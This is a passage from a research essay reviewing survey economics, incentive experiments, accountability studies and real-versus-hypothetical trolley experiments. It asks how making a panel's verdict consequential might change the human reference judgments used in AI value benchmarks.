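The weak point of this comparison is that nobody in Middleborough was assigned a belief at random. A resident who distrusts the town government may both doubt that it reads surveys and oppose giving it more money. He would then vote "no" in the real referendum too, so his "no" in the survey would be truthful. Discarding it would make the survey less representative of the town.

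Vossler and Watson list several controlled experiments, including Vossler and Evans (2009), that avoid this problem because the experimenters set the chance of influence. According to Vossler and Watson, these experiments typically find no bias once participants perceive consequences. This condition matters for a benchmark because a developer controls what it tells a panel but not whether the panel believes it.

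### Where beliefs come from

Later surveys suggest that such beliefs depend partly on the question itself. Groothuis, Mohr and colleagues (2015), in *Payment and Policy Consequentiality in Contingent Valuation*, analysed 591 replies to a postal survey in two North Carolina counties about a one-time tax for water conservation. The proposed tax ranged from $5 to $150 across respondents, and those who saw a higher tax were less likely to think that policymakers would take the survey into account. This makes some sense, since an expensive proposal is less likely to win a majority, but researchers who raise the price therefore also change how likely the survey seems to influence policy.

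In that survey, support didn't split cleanly between people who saw no chance of influence and people who saw some. From the lowest level of belief in the survey's influence to the highest, the shares in favour were 17%, 43%, 46%, 73% and 46%. People at the two lowest levels also ignored the size of the tax, as if the payment were hypothetical, even though those at the second level thought the survey might have some influence. Someone who answers 2 out of 5 may mean "practically none". But if people treat a slight chance as no chance, telling participants that there is a slight chance won't produce the truthful answers the theory predicts.

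Mohr, Groothuis and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring consequentiality*, found more support for the knife edge. They asked 737 people in the Appalachian region about a plan to manage stormwater, and used several definitions to sort them by whether they thought their answers could have consequences. Under every definition, willingness to pay was statistically indistinguishable from zero among people who saw no consequences, and the estimate for the others didn't differ significantly between definitions.

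The same study separates two beliefs that a tax proposal combines, namely that the survey will influence the policy and that the respondent will have to pay for it. These are close to believed influence and a personal stake. People who believed the survey would influence the policy were more likely to favour the plan, but believing they would have to pay had no effect on their votes. That is hard to reconcile with the theory, because someone who wants the plan and expects not to pay has more reason to vote for it than someone who expects to pay.

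People may also believe their answers have influence because they support the policy. Someone who wants cleaner streams may find it easier to imagine that the county will listen. Mohr and colleagues cite some studies that found more support among people who believed their answers mattered, and others that didn't. They also cite Kabaya (2020), who found that a text stressing a survey's relevance to policy raises support, while a text stressing the cost lowers it. A sentence meant only to make a question feel real can therefore push the answer in one direction. If a developer told a panel "we may adopt your rule to protect users", it would be hard to separate the effects of "we may adopt your rule" and "to protect users".

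### Many questions, with one of them real

The theory is strongest for a single question, but a benchmark has many. Survey economists face the same difficulty when they ask each person to make a series of choices. If the decision-maker considers all the answers together, an answer to one question can affect the outcome of another, and answering truthfully may no longer be in the participant's interest. A participant might think that an assistant should tell a relative in one particular case of self-harm, but expect the developer to conclude from her "yes" that users care little about privacy in general. She then has a reason to say "no". The worry is realistic because developers who train a model on reference judgments want it to generalise from them.

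Studies in which people make a series of choices don't settle how serious the problem is. Groothuis and colleagues report that Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau (2012) found that the amount people would pay depends on how strongly they believe in the survey's influence. Mohr and colleagues cite the same paper among studies that didn't find greater support among believers. Both accounts could be true, since one might describe a difference in degree and the other a difference in direction, but neither clearly confirms that any positive belief is enough for truthful answers.

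In a different setting, the standard solution among experimental economists is to ask a participant to make many choices, then draw one at random and pay out on that one alone. Each choice has a small but positive chance of being the one paid out, and each answer affects only its own outcome. The pqv argument then applies to every choice separately. A developer could do the same by promising to adopt the verdict on one item drawn at random from the benchmark, provided it kept the other verdicts from influencing its rules.

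Fitzgerald (2026), in *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects*, defends using stakes that are real, either with certainty or with some probability. He argues that researchers shouldn't drop real stakes just because several recent experiments found the same average answer with and without them. An equal average is weak evidence of how people react to a change in the question. For example, shoppers might offer the same price for a product in both conditions, but a sustainability label might raise their offers more when the money is imaginary. He re-analysed three experiments and found that comparing averages often gave a different result from comparing reactions, sometimes with the opposite sign.

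His argument applies to benchmarks that contain several versions of a scenario. The same overall share of people might favour telling a relative in invented and real cases, but learning that the user is seventeen might shift their judgments much more in one condition than in the other. A benchmark that scores whether a model reacts to such details as people do would then use the wrong reference, even though its averages were right.

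### Goods and duties

The people in these studies were deciding about ticket stubs, taxes and rivers, and the theory assumes that they care only about the outcome. An answer to a moral question may also matter to the person giving it because of how it reflects on her. Suppose that voting "yes" to a charitable proposal gives her satisfaction worth 25 cents, whatever the result, and that the proposal would leave her $3 worse off. If the vote of a nine-person panel is binding, a "yes" costs her 82 cents on average, more than the 25 cents, so she votes "no". If the chance that the vote counts falls to 20%, the expected cost falls to 16 cents and she votes "yes", though her preferences have not changed.

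Chen and Schonger (2022), in *Social preferences or sacred values?*, prove that people who care only about consequences make the same choice whatever the probability that it takes effect, as long as that probability is above zero. The same is true of people who put duty first and consider consequences only among the options that duty allows. People who trade duty off against consequences may choose differently as the probability changes.

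To test this, Chen and Schonger gave participants a sum of money and asked how much of it they would donate to an aid organisation. In the laboratory, participants sealed their decisions in envelopes, and a public random draw decided whether each envelope would be opened and carried out or shredded unread. Participants whose envelopes had a high chance of being opened gave 25% on average, and those whose envelopes had a low chance gave 38%. The laboratory study had only 71 participants, so that estimate is uncertain. In an online version with 902 participants, donations also rose, from 18% when the decision was certain to count to 27% when it had a 1% chance. Participants didn't spend less time on the decision when the chance was lower, so haste doesn't seem to explain the difference.

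Chen and Schonger warn that when duty plays a part, experiments that pay for only one choice out of many make people look more generous than they are when every choice counts. The distortion grows as each choice becomes less likely to be drawn. Benchmarks are especially prone to this distortion, since promising to adopt one verdict out of thousands gives each verdict only a tiny chance of being adopted.

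Distortion may not be the right word, though, when the question is what an assistant ought to do. A panel member may believe on principle that a user's privacy comes first, and also dread what could happen if nobody tells the family. She upholds the principle simply by voting for it, but her dread concerns what follows from the vote, so it weighs more when the rule is more likely to take effect. She might allow a message to the family if the vote is binding, and refuse it if the vote has only a 1% chance of being binding. Carson and colleagues treat the binding vote as the truth for practical purposes, which is reasonable when the subject is whether people would really pay $10. Her refusal might be more useful for a benchmark about the principles people profess, and her permission for one about the rules they would live under.

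The economic theory also assumes that *v* exists before anyone asks. Collectors who have bought and sold cards for years can put a price on an unfamiliar stub, but few people have a settled view on when software should break a confidence, and some will form one only while they discuss it. The theory also covers only the secret vote, not the discussion before it. A member who votes honestly may still exaggerate the dangers of one option while trying to persuade the other eight.

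A researcher could check whether these motives affect answers to a given item by telling different groups different, truthful chances that their verdict will count, as the Tucson experiment did. If support stays the same from 1% to 50%, the choice of probability matters little for that item. But to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a ten-point difference on an evenly divided yes-or-no question, the researcher needs about 390 independent answers in each condition, and more if people have deliberated together, because panel members influence each other's answers.

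## Whether consequences make people try harder

A panelist who weighed her time against a small chance of influencing the decision would skip the briefing, but real people may read it anyway, out of curiosity or a sense of duty. Researchers can measure effort by recording how long people spend on a task, how much information they look for, what they remember and how many mistakes they make. These measures may not improve together, since someone can spend longer on a problem and still get it wrong.

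Most of the evidence comes from experiments that pay for correct answers, because nobody can count mistakes on a question of value. A bonus affects only the person who earns it, but these experiments show how much harder people work when they have a strong reason to, and whether the extra work improves their answers.

### A month's income for a correct answer

In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) gave 1,236 university students in Nairobi puzzles known to mislead people. In one, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 shillings more than the ball. The intuitive answer is 10 shillings for the ball, but the correct answer is 5. In another, students estimated the probability that a woman with a positive mammogram has breast cancer. The figures they were given imply about 8%, but most people's answers are far too high because they overlook how rare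 the disease is.

Every student first answered two questions for a flat fee. Then the researchers offered a bonus for correct answers to two questions of a different type. In some sessions, chosen at random, the bonus was about $1.30, a typical amount for a laboratory. In the others it was about $130, more than the median student earned in a month. The researchers measured the time students spent on each question and the share they answered correctly.

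| Task | Average time with the $1.30 bonus | Change in time with the $130 bonus | Correct with the $1.30 bonus | Change in correct answers with the $130 bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions like the bat and ball | 157 seconds | +35% | 38% | +9.9 points |
| Probability, stated in percentages | 303 seconds | +47% | 11% | −2.7 points |
| Probability, stated in counts with a diagram | 369 seconds | +52% | 25% | +7.5 points |
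| Choosing cards to test an abstract rule | 175 seconds | +30% | 19% | −4.8 points |
| Choosing cards to test a drinking-age rule | 106 seconds | +28% | 59% | +2.8 points |

Students who could win $130 spent about 72 seconds longer per question on average, but only their improvement on the bat-and-ball questions was statistically significant. In a sixth task, students estimated a quantity after comparing it with an arbitrary number derived from their year of birth. They took 24% longer when the bonus was larger, but the number distorted their estimates just as much.

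The failure to improve on the abstract versions is fairly certain, because the data rule out gains of more than 3 or 4 points, but gains of 14 to 18 points remain possible on the more intuitive versions.

Enke and colleagues also asked 68 economists and economics students to predict the results. On average, they expected performance to improve by about 25% when a standard bonus replaced the flat fee, and by about another 25% with the very large bonus. But the students in the experiment took almost exactly as long for the flat fee as for the standard bonus. They scored about 3 points lower for the flat fee across the five tasks in the table, but everyone answered the flat-fee questions first, so practice may explain the difference.

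Among students with the same bonus, an extra minute went with only about one more percentage point of correct answers. The extra time helped so little because the probability questions require a method, and students who didn't know one couldn't find it by spending longer on the question. On the bat-and-ball questions, by contrast, people only need to doubt their first answer, which is then easy to check.

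Value items probably differ in the same way. A panelist may first think that a mother has a right to know about her daughter's self-harm, and a moment's doubt may be enough for her to ask whether the mother could be part of the problem. But however hard she concentrates, she needs information to judge how often such messages make matters worse.

### Which tasks respond to pay

Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, reviewed 74 experiments that compared people paid nothing, a little or a lot for good performance. The most common result was no change in average performance. Their sample combined studies from four economics journals with others they happened to know of, so their counts are only a rough guide.

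Pay helped most when attention was enough to do the task well. In a study by Libby and Lipe, people tried to remember 28 checks that an accountant might look for when auditing a firm. Those paid for each correct item spent about three minutes longer and recalled 12.0 items, compared with 9.8 for those paid a flat fee. When people only had to recognise the items on a list, paying per item made almost no difference (16.3 against 15.8). Kahneman and Peavler measured effort by the size of people's pupils, which widen during mental work. When the reward for remembering a word was five cents instead of one, people's pupils widened slightly more and they remembered 55% of the words instead of 18%.

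Results were weaker for judgment problems. Awasthi and Pratt offered about $2.40 for each correct answer to problems about probability, sample size and sunk costs. People spent 5.7 minutes instead of 4.2, but their error rate fell only from 46% to 41%. Hey showed people one price after another until they accepted one, and found that pay had no significant effect on how they searched.

Pay can also make answers worse. Glucksberg offered prizes for solving puzzles quickly. People offered prizes solved an easy version faster, but when the puzzle required an unusual idea, they took 11.1 minutes instead of 7.4 and fewer solved it. Camerer and Hogarth suggest that people who try harder may persist with the wrong approach. Someone eager to get a moral question right might similarly apply a familiar rule more strictly without asking whether it fits the case.

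An experiment by Ashton compared the effects of pay and information on how well people predicted the credit ratings of companies' bonds from three financial figures. With a flat fee, people got 4.64 right on average. A prize for the best performers raised this to 5.58, and asking for a written justification raised it to 5.31. People who received a score to guide their predictions got 6.38 right without a prize and 6.04 with one. The score improved predictions more than the prize did, and the prize may have led people to depart from the score. By analogy, a good briefing might improve a panel's judgments more than a promise that its verdict will count.

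Camerer and Hogarth found that pay had a more regular effect on the spread of answers than on their average. It often reduced the spread even when the average didn't change, probably because fewer people gave thoughtless answers. Fiorina and Plott studied committees of five people who had to agree on a point on a two-dimensional map of possible policies, and paid each member more the closer the chosen point was to the one she preferred. When they raised the payment from a few cents per unit of distance to between $1 and $3, the committees' average choice changed little, but the variance fell by about two-thirds.

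This result comes from a setting much like a panel, where a group made a joint decision that had no correct answer. It supports the worry that careless members make the public look more divided than it is. But these members had a personal stake in the outcome, so they may have bargained harder rather than thought more carefully, and Fiorina and Plott measured only the committees' final decisions.

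Camerer and Hogarth's review and the Nairobi experiment suggest different answers to how large an incentive has to be. In Camerer and Hogarth's count, going from no payment to a small one made a difference more often than raising an existing payment. In Nairobi, students worked no longer for $1.30 than for a flat fee, but clearly longer for $130. Neither finding is secure, because the review didn't sample studies systematically and Enke and colleagues didn't randomise the flat-fee comparison. Camerer and Hogarth also point out that people who volunteer for experiments usually want to do well anyway. This is likely to be true of people who accept an invitation to a citizens' assembly, but perhaps less so of people doing paid tasks online.

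### Having to explain oneself to others

A panelist who expects to defend her view to others has a reason to prepare, even if the case is invented. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews the large body of research on how this expectation affects judgments and choices. Summarising his findings in a 2017 interview with Government Executive, the psychologist Philip Tetlock said that most forms of accountability don't improve judgment. He said people become more self-critical only when they expect to answer to an audience they respect, don't know that audience's views, and feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done.

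*Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability* (1989) reports an experiment on these conditions, with three results:

- People who knew what their audience thought, and hadn't committed themselves, moved their own views toward it. This takes little effort.
- People who didn't know what their audience thought, and hadn't committed themselves, considered the question more flexibly and from several sides.
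- People who had already committed themselves to a position spent most of their effort defending it.

The experiment examined how people thought and what positions they took, but didn't test whether they reached better answers. The last group also worked hard, so measuring time spent or the number of arguments could make defensive thinking look like careful thinking.

The evidence on whether accountability reduces errors is mixed. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers's chapter on managing intelligence analysts, cites studies in which accountability made people's probability estimates more accurate and led them to attend more to evidence against their own hypothesis. It cites others in which accountability made people defensive, more willing to persist with a losing investment, and more easily distracted by weak evidence. The chapter also distinguishes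 between changing what people think and changing what they are willing to say. This is a serious problem for a benchmark, because the record looks the same whether the other panelists persuaded someone or that person only said what they wanted to hear.

A moderated group meets these conditions only for part of its discussion. Suppose the moderator tells nine strangers that they will have to explain their reasoning, then gives them five minutes to read about the user who has harmed herself. Each participant expects to answer to eight people whose views they don't know, and has no position to defend yet. This is close to Tetlock's ideal, except that participants may not care much about the respect of eight strangers. All of this is true whether the case is invented or real.

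Once people start to speak, the others learn what their audience thinks. Suppose that three members favour telling the relative, three oppose it and three are undecided. If the undecided members follow the first clear opinion they hear, the researchers would record a clear majority of six to three for whichever side spoke first. Members who have stated a verdict may also spend the rest of the half hour defending it.

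A moderator can prolong the useful phase, when members don't yet know one another's views, by asking for considerations on both sides before anyone gives a verdict and by ending with a secret ballot. This is harder over a series of items. By the tenth, everyone knows which member always puts privacy first, unless the organisers mix the groups.

Members of a group already have to answer to one another, so making their verdict count can add accountability only by adding another audience, such as the developer or the public. Members who can't tell what the developer wants have one more reason to examine their own views, but those who suspect that it wants a rule that is easy to apply may lean toward that rule. Members who represent an organisation have a similar difficulty. *Do the Right Thing* reports a simulated meeting in which staff of several advertising agencies discussed an advertisement.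 Accountability could lead them to emphasise what was acceptable to the people they answered to rather than the most accurate information.

Organisers could also ask each panel for written reasons, as Ashton did. Tetlock and Mellers distinguish between holding people to account for the accuracy of their conclusions and for how they reached them. A value item has no correct answer to check, so panels can be held to account only for their process. According to the chapter, critics of process accountability worry that it can turn into a bureaucratic ritual in which people focus on looking rigorous. Writing reasons for one item may make a group think, but after several dozen items its members will probably have learned which sentences satisfy the researchers.

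### Work that has a purpose, and work that nobody will use

In *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, Chandler and Kapelner (2012) varied what happened to people's answers afterwards, which the experiments on pay and accountability don't do. They hired 2,471 workers in the United States and India through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small payments. The workers had to click as close as possible to the centres of 90 cells in each image. The workers didn't know they were in an experiment, so they had no reason to behave well for the researchers' benefit.

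All the workers did the same job at the same rates, starting at 10 cents for the first image and falling to 2 cents. One group watched a video that thanked them and explained that they were marking tumour cells to help medical researchers. Another heard only that they were marking "objects of interest". A third group heard the same description and a warning that nobody would record their work.

| | Medical purpose | No stated purpose | Work discarded |
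|---|---|---|---|
| Workers assigned | 845 | 798 | 828 |
| Completed at least one image | 80.6% | 76.2% | 72.3% |
| Completed five or more | 45.6% | 37.1% | 34.3% |
| Cells marked within two pixels of the centre, average per worker | 67.6% | 65.1% | 61.4% |

The medical purpose led people to do more work, with about 23% more workers completing five or more images than in the group with no stated purpose. It had much less effect on quality. After allowing for the worker's country, Chandler and Kapelner found that the medical group was only 0.7 percentage points more accurate on individual images, with a margin of error of about 3 points. Workers in the United States may have improved by about 4 points, but those in India didn't improve.

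Discarding the work had the opposite pattern. It didn't significantly reduce the number of images, but accuracy was 7.2 points lower, or six or seven fewer correct cells out of the 90 in each image. The true loss may be larger, because somewhat more people in this group quit before finishing an image, and Chandler and Kapelner presume that those people would have done worse.

The workers in this group knew that their labels had no use, but also that nobody would check them. Chandler and Kapelner point out that such workers have no incentive to click carefully. In a survey afterwards, this group didn't rate the task as significantly less meaningful than workers who were given no purpose for it did, which suggests that the lack of checking mattered more than a sense of futility. But only people who finished the task answered the survey, so those who found it most pointless may be missing.

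People who deliberate on an invented case are more like the workers who were given no purpose than the workers whose labels were thrown away. Their verdict doesn't change how any real user is treated, but the researchers keep it and use it, and other members hear it immediately. If the organisers explain what the benchmark is for, the deliberators are more like the medical group. If the results carry over, this explanation would persuade more people to take part and to do more items, but it wouldn't make them noticeably more careful.

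People may become less accurate as they do more items. After ten images, workers' accuracy was 14 points lower than on their first five. Chandler and Kapelner suspect that the people who label very many images are those who work too fast, but tiredness could also explain the drop. Benchmark makers who use a worthy purpose to motivate each person to judge forty items might therefore collect more rushed or tired verdicts.

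### Extra effort without a correct answer

These experiments suggest that a promise of influence would have a modest effect on the effort of a panel that already has a moderator and a purpose. A bonus worth a month's income made students spend about 40% longer on a puzzle, and a developer's promise to consider a group's advice will be a much weaker incentive for most groups. Some people may care more about a stranger's safety than about money, so influence could increase their effort by more than the bonus did. But in Chen and Schonger's donation experiment, where the decision affected another person's welfare, people spent no less time on it when it was unlikely to count.

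Time is also a weaker measure of effort in a moderated discussion than in a laboratory, because the organisers decide when the discussion ends. If every half-hour discussion in a benchmark of 5,000 items lasted 40% longer, the panels would need 9,000 more hours. Without the extra time, a group whose verdict counts can only use the same half hour better, for example by asking about the user's age or by letting a quiet member finish. Researchers could measure this by counting the questions members ask and the considerations they raise on each side, and by testing how much of the opposing case they can state afterwards.

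Researchers would still need to know whether the verdicts improved. Camerer and Hogarth put tasks without a correct answer in a separate category, where pay can change what people do but nobody can say that they did it better. If a careless value judgment is one that its author would easily abandon, researchers could test for carelessness by asking the same people again two weeks later, with the item slightly reworded. Suppose that 30% of panelists change their answer after an ordinary hypothetical discussion and 20% do so after one whose verdict might count. The consequence would then have made their judgments more stable, whichever way they voted. But a panelist who spent the discussion defending her first opinion would also give the same answer two weeks later, so the researchers would have to check that panelists can state the other side's reasons too.

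## Whether people judge moral cases differently when the outcome is real

People may decide differently when the outcome is real, even if they think no harder about it. Moral psychologists mostly study decisions with invented cases. The best known is the trolley problem, proposed by the philosopher Philippa Foot in 1967. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can pull a lever to divert it to a side track, where it will kill one person. Pulling the lever is the utilitarian choice, the one that does the least harm overall. People who refuse often think it is worse to cause one death than to let five happen. Researchers cannot stage this, but several teams have built milder versions with real outcomes, or outcomes that participants believed were real, and compared what people did with what people say about invented cases.

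### Five mice or one

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, brought students at Ghent University one at a time into a room with two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. An experimenter explained that in 20 seconds a machine would give the five mice a very painful but non-lethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send the shock to the single mouse. The experimenter then started the timer. No mouse received a shock, but the students learned this only afterwards.

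Of the 192 students who made this choice, 84% pressed the button. Another 83 students from the same pool read a description of the same scene, and 66% of them said they would press it. Refusing was about twice as common in the hypothetical version (34%) as in the real one (16%). With groups of this size, the 18-point gap has a margin of error of about 11 points, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 29 points.

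All the students had also rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how appropriate it would be to sacrifice one person for several in ten standard hypothetical dilemmas. In the hypothetical group, these ratings predicted the answer about the mice. Each extra point roughly doubled the odds of saying "yes" (an odds ratio of 2.14), which would raise a 66% chance to about 81%. In the real group, the odds ratio was 1.35, which would raise an 84% chance to about 88%, and the researchers couldn't distinguish it from no effect. But among the students in that group who pressed the button, those who had approved more of sacrifice did so sooner, doubted their decision less and felt less uncomfortable about it.

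Students who scored higher on psychopathy, or who enjoyed hard thinking more, approved more of sacrifice in the ten dilemmas, but neither trait predicted who pressed the real button. Other researchers had taken the link with psychopathy to mean that utilitarian answers come from a lack of empathy. Bostyn and colleagues doubt that this holds for real decisions, because students are unlikely to have felt more for an imaginary mouse than for a real one.

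The real condition depended on the students believing that a shock might come. When asked afterwards how sure they had been that no shock would come, they gave an average of 55%, and 12 said they had been certain. Hindsight may have raised these figures, because the students had already seen the timer run out without a shock. Most students also said they had felt very uncomfortable, and leaving out the sceptics didn't change the results. If the economists' theory holds for moral choices, a roughly even chance of harm should be more than enough to make people choose as if the harm were certain.

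The design has two other weaknesses. Assignment wasn't random, because the researchers gave the hypothetical version to the students who remained in the pool. The hypothetical group also answered the question about the mice straight after the ten dilemmas, whereas the others came to the laboratory one or two weeks later. Someone who has just rated ten sacrifices will probably answer an eleventh similarly, so part of the stronger link in the hypothetical group may come from the timing rather than from the mice being imaginary.

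### Objections to the mouse study

In 2019, the journal that published the study printed four commentaries on it and a reply by Bostyn and Roets, *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?* Two of the commentaries dealt with the statistics.

Evans and Brandt pointed out that a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in another don't show that the two groups differ. They tested the difference directly and found that it wasn't significant. Bostyn and Roets accept the point but argue that the combined sample gave this test less than a 50% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference. They had included the 83 students in the hypothetical group only to check that the dilemma still made sense with mice in place of people. They say that the real group had an 80% chance of revealing an odds ratio of 1.74 and a 97% chance of revealing one of 2.14, the size they found in the hypothetical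 group. They conclude that there is good evidence for no link in the real group.

Their published statistics are less reassuring than these percentages. Working back from those statistics gives a plausible range of about 0.7 to 2.7 for the true odds ratio in the real group, which includes 2.14. The range is wide partly because only about 30 of the 192 students left the button alone, so there were few refusals to predict. The hypothetical dilemmas may have predicted real behaviour as well as they predicted hypothetical answers, or not at all, and the mouse study doesn't show which. Researchers on both sides also calculated Bayes factors, which measure how strongly data favour one hypothesis over another. Evans and Brandt's leaned toward no difference between the groups, and Bostyn and Roets's leaned slightly more toward a difference. According to the reply, neither is strong enough to decide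 the matter.

Plunkett and Greene combined the students' ratings of the two options in each dilemma into a single score, and found a borderline link between this score and the real choice. Bostyn and Roets replied that the combined score discards information and that nobody should rely on a borderline result. Plunkett and Greene also argued, more broadly, that trolley problems were meant to reveal how people in general think, and never to predict which people will act. For example, the problems can help show why people react differently to diverting a trolley with a lever and to pushing someone off a footbridge to stop it.

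Few benchmarks need to predict what each participant will do. A value benchmark needs the share of people who give each answer, and sometimes how that share changes when a detail changes. The mouse study's evidence on these shares is the gap between 84% and 66%. The statistical dispute about the ten dilemmas does not affect that gap.

### From mice to people

Bostyn's group later used human victims and real shocks. In *Beyond Hypotheticals*, Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues (2024) presented 438 participants with three people who were secretly working with the researchers. Two of the three would receive a painful but safe electric shock unless the participant redirected it to the third. In the close-up version, described in Bostyn's *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*, participants who wanted to spare the pair had to approach the third person, make eye contact and press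 a button on that person's shoulder. Other participants could redirect the shock from a distance, which made no difference to what people chose.

The participants had answered hypothetical dilemmas two weeks earlier, and this time their answers did predict their choices. The researchers later added a second study, bringing the total to 794 people, and reported in *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (2025) that hypothetical answers "moderately predict real-life behavior". Bostyn, writing for general readers, calls the connection "only very modest".

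This study differed from the mouse study in several ways, so it is unclear which difference changed the result. The victims were people, as in most of the hypothetical dilemmas. Participants chose between two victims and one instead of five and one, which weakens the case for intervening and may have divided them more evenly. Even the first version had more than twice as many participants, which made a modest link easier to detect. The simplest explanation is that a modest link also existed in the mouse study, where the estimate of 1.35 was in the right direction, but that study was too small to show it.

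The second result therefore undermines the claim, which Bostyn and colleagues made after the mouse study, that hypothetical dilemmas have little predictive value for behaviour. People who approve more of sacrifice in hypothetical cases are somewhat more likely to choose it in real ones. But this correlation is compatible with the gap between 84% and 66% in how many people act. If everyone became a little more willing to intervene when the case was real, hypothetical answers would still rank people correctly from least to most willing, but would underestimate the share who intervene.

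*Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (Dickinson, 2026) offers independent evidence of a link. Dickinson replaced the people on the trolley tracks with other participants' $1 bonuses, and 301 people decided in 15 scenarios whether to pull the lever. They knew that he would draw one scenario at random and carry out one person's choice in it. That person kept her own bonus whatever she chose, so she had no financial stake in the outcome.

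Dickinson had asked the same people about life-and-death trolley cases four or five years earlier. Those who had always chosen the fewest deaths were about 13 percentage points more likely to always choose the fewest lost bonuses in the later study. When he counted only scenarios in which both options harmed someone, the difference fell to 7 points, which could be chance. The scenarios he left out are hardly dilemmas, since one option harms nobody. The earlier answers may therefore reflect careful reading as much as a particular moral outlook.

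Scores on a cognitive reflection test, which uses puzzles such as the bat-and-ball problem, best predicted the real choices. High scorers were more likely to be consistently utilitarian with real bonuses but less likely to be so with imaginary lives. The reversal could be due to the switch from lives to money or to the switch from hypothetical to real outcomes. Dickinson also notes that his stakes were low.

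Bostyn's group published a replication of the original mouse study in 2025, and Dickinson describes the results of that line of research as mixed.

### What people notice when the case is in front of them

Participants in the shock experiment made a decision, watched the confederates receive the shocks, and then faced the same choice again. About a third switched, mainly to spread the pain more evenly. Bostyn says that a participant's first decision did not predict the second. Both findings can be true if one option was popular both times. For example, if four in five people chose it each time, regardless of their first choice, about a third would still switch.

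Participants gave reasons that don't fit the usual contrast between reducing harm and refusing to cause it. Some thought it was worse to suffer alone, and one said that the single person was already unlucky to be sitting alone, while the pair had each other. Others didn't want to be responsible for choosing a victim and left it to fate.

A benchmark item that mentions only "one person or two" leaves out who is sitting alone and who has already suffered. A longer written item could include these facts, since they didn't depend on the shocks being real. That would help only if missing detail is why hypothetical and real answers differ, and FeldmanHall and colleagues (2012) have evidence that it is part of the reason.

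In *What We Say and What We Do*, FeldmanHall and colleagues gave people a choice between keeping money and sparing another person painful shocks. People said they would give up more money to prevent the shocks than they did when the money and the shocks were real. In a second study, the researchers gradually added context to the hypothetical version, and with each addition the answers moved closer to what people really did.

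### Which way the answers move

In FeldmanHall's experiment, the person deciding had a personal stake, and it's easy to be generous with imaginary money. Self-interest can't explain the result of the mouse study, because the students gained nothing either way. Even among studies without a personal stake, real choices don't always differ from hypothetical ones in the same direction.

Colman, Gold and Pulford (2019), in another commentary on the mouse study, describe their own 2014 experiment. Children in a Ugandan orphanage stood to lose a meal that the researchers had already allocated to them. Participants could click a switch so that one child lost a meal instead of five.

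| Who would suffer | Participants | Acted in the real version | Said they would act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five mice or one | Belgian students | 84% | 66% |
| Five children or one | British | 80% | 91% |
| Five children or one | Chinese | 49% | 73% |

People were more willing to intervene than the hypothetical answers suggested in the mice case, but less willing in the meals case. As with the economists' surveys, the direction of the error depends on the case, so no standard correction would work. The gap between the two nationalities was also larger in the real version, at 31 points compared with 18 in the hypothetical one. A benchmark that compared countries' values using hypothetical answers would have understated this gap.

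Both teams have offered explanations for the difference. Colman and colleagues stress that one study harmed mice and the other harmed people, and that people may redistribute pain differently from other losses. They also cite research showing that calm people are bad at predicting what they will do when emotional, which could explain why students underestimated their willingness to press the button. Bostyn and Roets reply that the meals existed only because of the experiment, so the children were better off whatever participants chose. The children's loss would also come weeks later on another continent, whereas the students could see the mice. None of these explanations has been tested directly, and each implies a different prediction for the question about the user who has harmed herself. A panel can't see her, which makes her more like the children, but the harm she faces is physical,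 like the harm to the mice.

### Judging an act and committing it

Colman and colleagues also object that the mouse study never measured moral judgment. Participants in the hypothetical group answered "Would you press the button?", so they were predicting their own behaviour. In most research on trolley problems, participants judge whether the act would be right or permissible. Bostyn and colleagues had asked whether the acts in the ten dilemmas were appropriate, but did not ask this about the mice.

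People's moral judgments, their predictions of what they would do, and their actual choices don't always agree. For example, a woman might believe that someone whose friend is harming herself ought to tell the friend's mother, but predict that she would keep quiet herself because she couldn't bear to lose the friendship. When it happens, she might tell the mother after all. Her prediction would then be false, but nothing she did could show that her judgment about what a friend should do was mistaken.

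In 2015, the team that ran the orphanage experiment measured both judgments and actions. Some participants could save five children's meals with the usual switch, while others had to drag a photograph of one child into the path of the threat, as in the footbridge case. More people judged the act permissible with the switch than with the photograph. The researchers found no significant difference in how many people acted, although they warn that this doesn't prove there was none. People's judgments were still related to what they did, which suggests that moral judgment is one of several influences on behaviour.

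A gap between judgment and act therefore counts against a reference judgment only if the benchmark is meant to describe how people act. The mouse study shows that a benchmark's makers are probably wrong if they say that 66% of people would press the button. It doesn't bear on the claim that 66% think pressing it is right, because nobody asked the students who pressed the button whether they thought it was right. Most value benchmarks are meant to describe what people think is right. Panel members who are asked whether an assistant may tell a relative are judging what would be acceptable, not predicting what they would do themselves.

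There are good reasons to base a benchmark on people's judgments rather than their actions. In FeldmanHall's experiment, people let others suffer for money more readily than they had said they would. A developer who wanted an assistant to have good values would have little reason to prefer what people did to what they said they would do. In the remaining commentary on the mouse study, Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019) argue that hypothetical judgments matter even when they don't match behaviour. Few people ever face a dilemma like the trolley problem, they say, but everyone judges those who do and uses those judgments to decide whom to trust. Bostyn and Roets largely agree, but think such choices are more common than that. They count even a white lie, because it does a small wrong for a greater good.

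Asking people what is right doesn't remove every worry, partly because a hypothetical answer may misreport the person's judgment. Bostyn and colleagues speculate that people answering hypothetical questions may be saying what makes them look principled. If a third of students claimed they would leave the button alone because refusing sounds more decent, a question about what is right could draw insincere answers for the same reason.

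The other reason is that people may sincerely judge a real case differently from an invented one. Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014), in *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, tested this with a laboratory version of the trolley problem, in which participants judged real decisions that could make people taking part in a quiz lose their winnings. Colman and colleagues report that moral judgments of the real decisions differed from judgments of the corresponding hypothetical ones. Of the experiments here, this is the closest to what a reference judgment records, because participants said what they thought was right. However, the stakes were modest sums of money, and the setting strongly affected judgments even when everything was hypothetical. In trolley cases, people's judgments depend on the role of the person who decides, but this effect reversed when Gold and colleagues put the same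 structure into a more familiar setting.

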